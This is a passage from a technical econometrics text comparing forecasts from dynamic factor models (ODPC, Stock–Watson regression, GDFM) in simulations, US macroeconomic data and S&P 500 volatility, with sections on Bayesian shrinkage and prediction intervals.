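| Without limit | Without limit | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | 1.190 |

With 480 months of data, going from 100 to 1,000 series reduces the total forecast error variance by only 0.6%. The best forecast from the series' own past has an error variance of 1.436. Even an infinite panel would reduce that by 17%, which lowers the root mean squared error by 9%, so gains of that size in real data would be respectable.

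The first column depends on the series and the horizon. If a series responds to the factor one month late, future common shocks don't affect its one-month forecast, because today's factor already determines next month's common component. Twelve months ahead, future common shocks account for 92% of the factor's variance in this example, so even knowing today's factor exactly would explain only the other 8%.

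Persistent noise can lower the values in the second column, but only if the forecaster predicts the noise too. With a month-to-month correlation of 0.8, forecasting the noise from its own past would reduce the 1 to 0.36, a far larger gain than any number of extra series could provide. Barigozzi and Hallin note that macroeconomic forecasters commonly ignore the idiosyncratic component, apparently without harm, but warn against doing so as a general rule. They say it can be damaging in panels of financial volatility, for example, where that component is often large and persistent.

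### Direct and iterated forecasts

Stock and Watson's method forecasts the series directly from the factors:

1. Estimate the factors by principal components, using data up to date T.
2. Regress xᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ on the factors at date t, for all dates up to T − h. The regression can also include lags of the factors and of the series itself.
3. Apply the coefficients to the factors at date T.

The forecaster runs a separate regression for each horizon. For growth over the next year, the dependent variable is the sum of the next twelve monthly growth rates.

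The iterated method instead forecasts the factors and then applies the loadings. If the factors follow a VAR with one lag and coefficient matrix A, the forecast of the common components is Λ̂ÂʰF̂_T. Peña and colleagues use the same idea for ODPC. They fit an automatically chosen univariate time-series model to each component, extend the component h periods, and put the result into the reconstruction formula. With one component and one lag, this gives

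x̂ᵢ,T₊ₕ = aᵢ + b₀ᵢ f̂_T₊ₕ + b₁ᵢ f̂_T₊ₕ₋₁.

If the intercept is zero and both loadings are 0.5, a component of 2 today and a forecast of 1 for next month give a forecast for the series of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Only next month's component has to be forecast, because today's value, f̂_T, is already available from the sample.

The iterated method uses the data more efficiently when the model for the factors is right, but when the model is wrong, its errors can compound with each step. Suppose a factor is the sum of a persistent part, with variance 0.6 and a monthly correlation of 0.95, and white noise with variance 0.4. Its values have a correlation of 0.57 one month apart and 0.32 twelve months apart. An autoregression with one lag, iterated twelve times, implies a twelve-month correlation of 0.57¹², or about 0.001, so its forecast is almost exactly the factor's mean. A direct twelve-month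 regression estimates the 0.32 correlation from the data. Adding lags to the autoregression would narrow this gap but require estimating more coefficients.

Direct regressions can also easily combine data of different frequencies. Hounyo and Li forecast quarterly series from monthly factors by replacing each factor with a weighted average of its recent monthly values. The weight on the value from j months ago is often set proportional to exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²), so each factor needs only two weight parameters, however many months are included. With θ₁ = −0.69 and θ₂ = 0, each month counts half as much as the one after it, and three months get weights of 57%, 29% and 14%.

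### Adding the two forecasts

A series is the sum of its common and idiosyncratic components, so a forecaster can predict each component separately and add the results. Barigozzi and Hallin prove that this sum is the best linear forecast for the dynamic split of the GDFM, but not in general for the static split.

In the GDFM, the common and idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated at all leads and lags, so the past of one doesn't help to predict the other. Given the pasts of both components, the best forecast of each uses only its own past, and adding the two forecasts gives the best forecast of the series. The static split guarantees zero correlation only within the same period, so each component's past may help to predict the other, and separate forecasts ignore this.

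The earlier example from Gersing and colleagues, in which only a few series respond to the lag of a persistent factor, shows the drawback. If the factor has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 from one month to the next, the static split divides series 1's common component, fₜ₋₁, into a static common component, 0.8fₜ, and a remainder, fₜ₋₁ − 0.8fₜ, which it counts as idiosyncratic.

| | Next month's value | Forecast from its own past |
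|---|---|---|
| Static common component | 0.8fₜ₊₁ | 0.64fₜ |
| Remainder | fₜ − 0.8fₜ₊₁ | 0 |
| Sum | fₜ | 0.64fₜ |

The remainder is white noise, so its past doesn't help predict it. The sum of the forecasts differs from the true value, fₜ, by 0.36fₜ. This adds 0.13 to the error variance, even though fₜ is already known. For a general correlation a, the loss is (1 − a²)². It falls from 1 for a white-noise factor to 0.04 when a = 0.9, so the problem is minor for very persistent factors.

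As in the earlier white-noise example, regressing series 1 directly on last month's factor avoids the loss.

Barigozzi and Hallin also prove that, on average, the GDFM sum is at least as good as any linear forecast from the static components, because the dynamic components contain all the information in the static ones. They state that its squared error is almost surely no larger, but their proof doesn't establish this, since a forecaster with more information can still make a larger error in a particular month.

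A more important limitation is that the comparison ignores estimation error. It assumes the forecaster knows the true present and past values of the common components of all series, and of the idiosyncratic component of the series to be forecast. In the example, the GDFM's advantage of 0.13 would disappear if estimating its components added more than 0.13 to the error variance. This could easily happen in a short sample, because estimates of the spectral density converge slowly.

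### Simulated forecasts

Peña and colleagues compared one-step forecasts from ODPC, Stock and Watson's regression, and the one-sided GDFM estimators of 2005 and 2015. They simulated 500 panels for each design and size, with 50, 100 or 200 series and the same number of periods. All methods used the correct number of factors and lags. The common component and the noise each had an average variance of 1.

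In one pair of designs, the factor followed a moving average process and the loadings had three lags. In the other pair, the factor followed a persistent autoregressive process and the loadings had two lags. The table gives the mean squared forecast error for selected sizes when the noise is uncorrelated over time.

| Factor | T | n | ODPC | Stock–Watson | GDFM, 2005 | GDFM, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
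| Moving average | 50 | 50 | **1.460** | 1.542 | 1.510 | 1.742 |
| Moving average | 200 | 200 | **1.232** | 1.360 | 1.302 | 1.448 |
| Autoregressive | 50 | 50 | 1.268 | **1.243** | 1.286 | 1.712 |
| Autoregressive | 200 | 50 | 1.110 | **1.086** | 1.095 | 1.202 |
| Autoregressive | 200 | 100 | 1.092 | **1.078** | 1.087 | 1.174 |
| Autoregressive | 200 | 200 | **1.073** | 1.079 | 1.089 | 1.174 |

With moving average factors, ODPC had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of panel size and noise type, by up to 9%. One likely reason is that principal components estimate the fourth static factor poorly in this design, while ODPC doesn't have to estimate the four factors separately. The four eigenvalues calculated earlier for the design's loadings ranged from 1.28 down to 0.02.

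With autoregressive factors, ODPC forecast better in nine of the 18 combinations, Stock and Watson's method did better in eight, and they tied in one. ODPC did better in all six combinations with 200 series, but Stock and Watson's method did better in five of the six with 50. The gaps were about 2% at most.

In the autoregressive design, noise contributes 1 to the forecast error and the future common shock about 0.03, so no method could get much below 1.03. Estimation error therefore accounts for only about 0.04 of ODPC's 1.073 with 200 series and 200 periods. In the moving average design, the shocks are larger and the lowest achievable error is about 1.15.

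None of the factor methods forecast the idiosyncratic component. This doesn't reduce accuracy when the noise is unpredictable, but half of the designs had autocorrelated noise, with coefficients drawn between −0.9 and 0.9. Forecasting that noise from its own past would have reduced its contribution to the forecast error from 1 to about 0.73 on average. In the autoregressive design with such noise, the errors of ODPC and Stock and Watson's method never differed by more than 0.023, so forecasting the noise would have improved accuracy far more than choosing the better of the two methods.

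The 2015 GDFM estimator had the highest error in all 36 combinations, despite the theoretical advantage of the dynamic split. These designs all have a finite number of static factors, so the estimator's greater generality did not help, while its estimation error remained.

It did better in a fifth design with no small set of true factors, in which each series was the running total of independent autoregressive processes. With 100 series, 50 periods and five factors, its error was 0.972, compared with 1.041 for ODPC. The series had an average variance of 1, so neither forecast was very useful. With 200 periods and a single factor, the errors were 0.884 for the 2015 estimator, 0.826 for ODPC and 0.963 for Stock and Watson's method.

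### Ninety-four US series around the financial crisis

Peña and colleagues then applied the methods to 94 monthly US series from January 1960 to February 2014. They forecast four of the series 12 and 24 months ahead, for 84 successive target months. They give the test period as January 2008 to December 2014, but this cannot be right because the data end in February 2014. An 84-month test period ending that month would begin in March 2007.

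The benchmark was a seasonal ARIMA model, which forecasts each series from its own past. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to this benchmark, so values below 1 are improvements. Ranges show the results for different numbers of lags.

| Series | Months ahead | ODPC | Stock–Watson | GDFM, 2005 | GDFM, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jobless claims | 12 | 0.88–0.91 | 1.00–1.03 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.99 |
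| S&P industrials index | 12 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.01–1.03 | 1.00–1.02 | 1.00 |
| Real money stock (M2) | 12 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.87 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.03–1.06 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.96 |
| Initial jobless claims | 24 | 0.71–0.73 | 1.09–1.12 | 0.88–1.01 | 1.00 |
| S&P industrials index | 24 | 0.90–0.91 | 1.06–1.08 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.99 |
| Real money stock (M2) | 24 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.80 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.86 |
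| Industrial production | 24 | 0.87–0.90 | 1.04–1.06 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.94 |

ODPC gave the best forecast in five of the eight cases, Stock and Watson's method in two and the GDFM estimator of 2005 in one. ODPC also had the largest gain, 29% for jobless claims two years ahead. Peña and colleagues conclude that the four methods performed similarly, with a small advantage for ODPC.

Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the 84 overlapping two-year forecasts cover only three and a half separate two-year periods, all around one deep recession and its recovery. Every factor method was also limited to one factor and its lags, although standard criteria find as many as eight static factors in similar US data. This limit probably hurts Stock and Watson's method most, since that method normally uses several factors.

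The comparison with the benchmark, by contrast, puts the factor methods at a disadvantage, because the seasonal ARIMA model forecasts the whole series while the factor methods again leave out the idiosyncratic component. Adding a forecast of that component might have improved their results, especially where they were less accurate than the benchmark.

Results from other tests of the GDFM also depend on the series and the method. Gersing and colleagues report that the GDFM forecast US consumer price inflation better than Stock and Watson's method in *Dynamic factor model with infinite-dimensional factor space: forecasting* (Forni, Giovannelli, Lippi and Soccorsi, 2018). But Peña and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier comparisons of both one-sided GDFM estimators with rival methods.

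### Volatility of S&P 500 stocks

In a larger and more recent test, *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection* (Ammon and Heinz, 2026) forecasts the volatility of S&P 500 stocks one month ahead, from January 1990 to February 2025. Each forecast uses the previous 120 months of data on an average of 445 stocks, so n is almost four times T.

Unlike Peña and colleagues, they forecast both components. For each stock, they added a forecast based on the factors to an ARMA forecast of the idiosyncratic part. (An ARMA model predicts a series from its own past values and past forecast errors.) They compared these combined forecasts with those from ARMA models that use no estimated factors. One version had separate coefficients for each stock, and the others shared coefficients across all stocks in an industry or in the whole market.

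The first column of results gives the mean squared error in forecasting the logarithm of each stock's variance. The second gives the annualised standard deviation of a portfolio built from the forecasts to minimise risk. Every portfolio uses the same forecasts of correlations between stocks.

| Method | Squared forecast error | Portfolio risk |
|---|---|---|
| GDFM | 0.495 | 9.87% |
| Static factors | 0.501 | 10.09% |
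| ARMA, separate coefficients | 0.502 | 9.78% |
| ARMA, same coefficients within industries | 0.495 | 9.27% |
| ARMA, same coefficients for all stocks | 0.496 | 9.13% |
| Realised GARCH, a standard volatility model | 0.597 | 10.34% |

Compared with separate ARMA models, the GDFM reduced the squared error by 1.4% and static factors by 0.2%. These gains are small even though volatilities move together strongly. A stock's own past volatility already reflects the market-wide movements, which are persistent, so the factors add little to one-month-ahead forecasts.

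Sharing coefficients across stocks matched the GDFM's accuracy without estimating any factors. With 120 months of data, separate ARMA coefficients for each stock are noisy, whereas the market-wide version estimates just two coefficients from all the stocks together. Ammon and Heinz show that this version is a restricted dynamic factor model if the stocks' surprises contain common shocks. Each stock has its own loading on a shock, but its effect fades at the same rate for every stock. This restriction is probably not exactly true, but it reduces estimation error.

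The methods rank differently when judged by the portfolios. If a forecaster overstates every stock's volatility by the same proportion, the squared error rises but the portfolio does not change, because it depends only on relative volatilities. Ammon and Heinz therefore separate the errors common to all stocks in a month from the errors in the differences between stocks. The methods with shared coefficients had the smallest errors in the differences, at 0.335, compared with 0.338 for the GDFM and 0.347 for static factors.

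This can't be the whole explanation, because separate ARMA models had larger errors in the differences (0.342) than the GDFM but produced a less risky portfolio. Much of the gap arose in 2005–2009, when portfolio risk was 11.55% with the GDFM, 10.53% with separate ARMA models and 8.98% with market-wide coefficients.

### Targeted factors and Bayesian methods

Hounyo and Li's targeted factors, described earlier, forecast US series such as GDP, inflation, unemployment, asset prices and volatility better than ordinary principal components did, at horizons from one quarter to two years. Hounyo and Li report further gains from boosting, which builds a forecast gradually from many small regressions. They also found that the most useful predictors changed sharply during the COVID-19 crisis. Predictors that worked well before 2020 may therefore not have worked afterwards, so forecasters have to keep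 updating their selection.

Bayesian methods, which shrink the coefficients instead of reducing the number of predictors, are the main alternative to factors for large panels. When the factors are pervasive, the two approaches can give similar forecasts. Ridge regression, a simple Bayesian method, multiplies the ordinary least squares coefficient on each principal component by λ/(λ + c), where λ is the component's eigenvalue and c sets the amount of shrinkage. Factor regression multiplies the first r coefficients by 1 and the others by 0.

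In the earlier panel of 100 series with eigenvalues of 101 and 1, setting c = 10 keeps 91% of the coefficient on the factor and 9% of each of the others. With 1,000 series and c = 30, it keeps 97% and 3%. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin show in a 2024 article that the two methods are equivalent in the limit. A Bayesian VAR shrinks the coefficients in each of its equations in a similar way, but usually shrinks those on a series' own lags less. It can therefore use persistent idiosyncratic movements that a pure factor forecast ignores.

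Evidence on Bayesian VARs suggests that the usual tests of factor forecasts may overstate their accuracy. These pseudo-out-of-sample tests use only data for past dates, but they use the revised figures that statistical agencies published later. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) compared such tests with forecasts made from the figures available at the time. Accurate forecasts were substantially harder to make in real time, and the ranking of the models could change. The US test of ODPC used data downloaded once, at a later date, so its ranking might change too. Stock volatilities calculated from recorded prices avoid this problem.

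### What a prediction interval covers

The three sources of error also determine how wide a forecast interval should be. In this section's first example, with 100 series and 480 months, the approximate 95% intervals for next month are as follows.

| Quantity | Errors included | Half-width | Half-width as n and T grow without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected common component, given the past | Estimation | 0.20 | 0 |
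| Actual common component | Estimation and future common shocks | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| The series itself | All three | 2.15 | 2.14 |

Barigozzi and D'Innocenzo (2026), in *High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models with Score-Driven Dynamics*, derive intervals of the first kind and call them prediction intervals. They first estimate static factors by principal components, then model the factors' expected values or their variances. In the model for expected values, with one factor, next period's expected value is

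μₜ₊₁ = φμₜ + κuₜ,

where uₜ measures how far the latest factor value was from what the model expected.

The model is called "score-driven" because it calculates uₜ from the score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood. If the surprises are normally distributed, uₜ is the surprise, v. If they follow a Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which makes extreme values more likely, uₜ becomes v/(1 + v²/ν), with v measured in units of the distribution's scale. For ν = 5, surprises of 1 and 5 both give uₜ = 0.83. An extreme month therefore moves the forecast no more than an ordinary one, which should help after an event such as the start of the pandemic.

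For series i, the interval covers the loading multiplied by μₜ, or the corresponding conditional variance in the other version of the model. It does not depend on how the analyst normalises the factors. Barigozzi and D'Innocenzo prove that the estimation error goes to zero at the rate 1/√n or 1/√T, whichever is larger, apart from the effect of the starting values, which dies out. The interval can therefore become arbitrarily narrow in a large panel, although the next observation remains uncertain.

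The ±0.20 interval in the table would contain the series itself only about 15% of the time, not 95%. An interval for the series must also account for the variances of the future common shocks and of the unpredicted idiosyncratic part. The model does not specify the dynamics of the idiosyncratic component, so the second variance has to come from a separate forecast.
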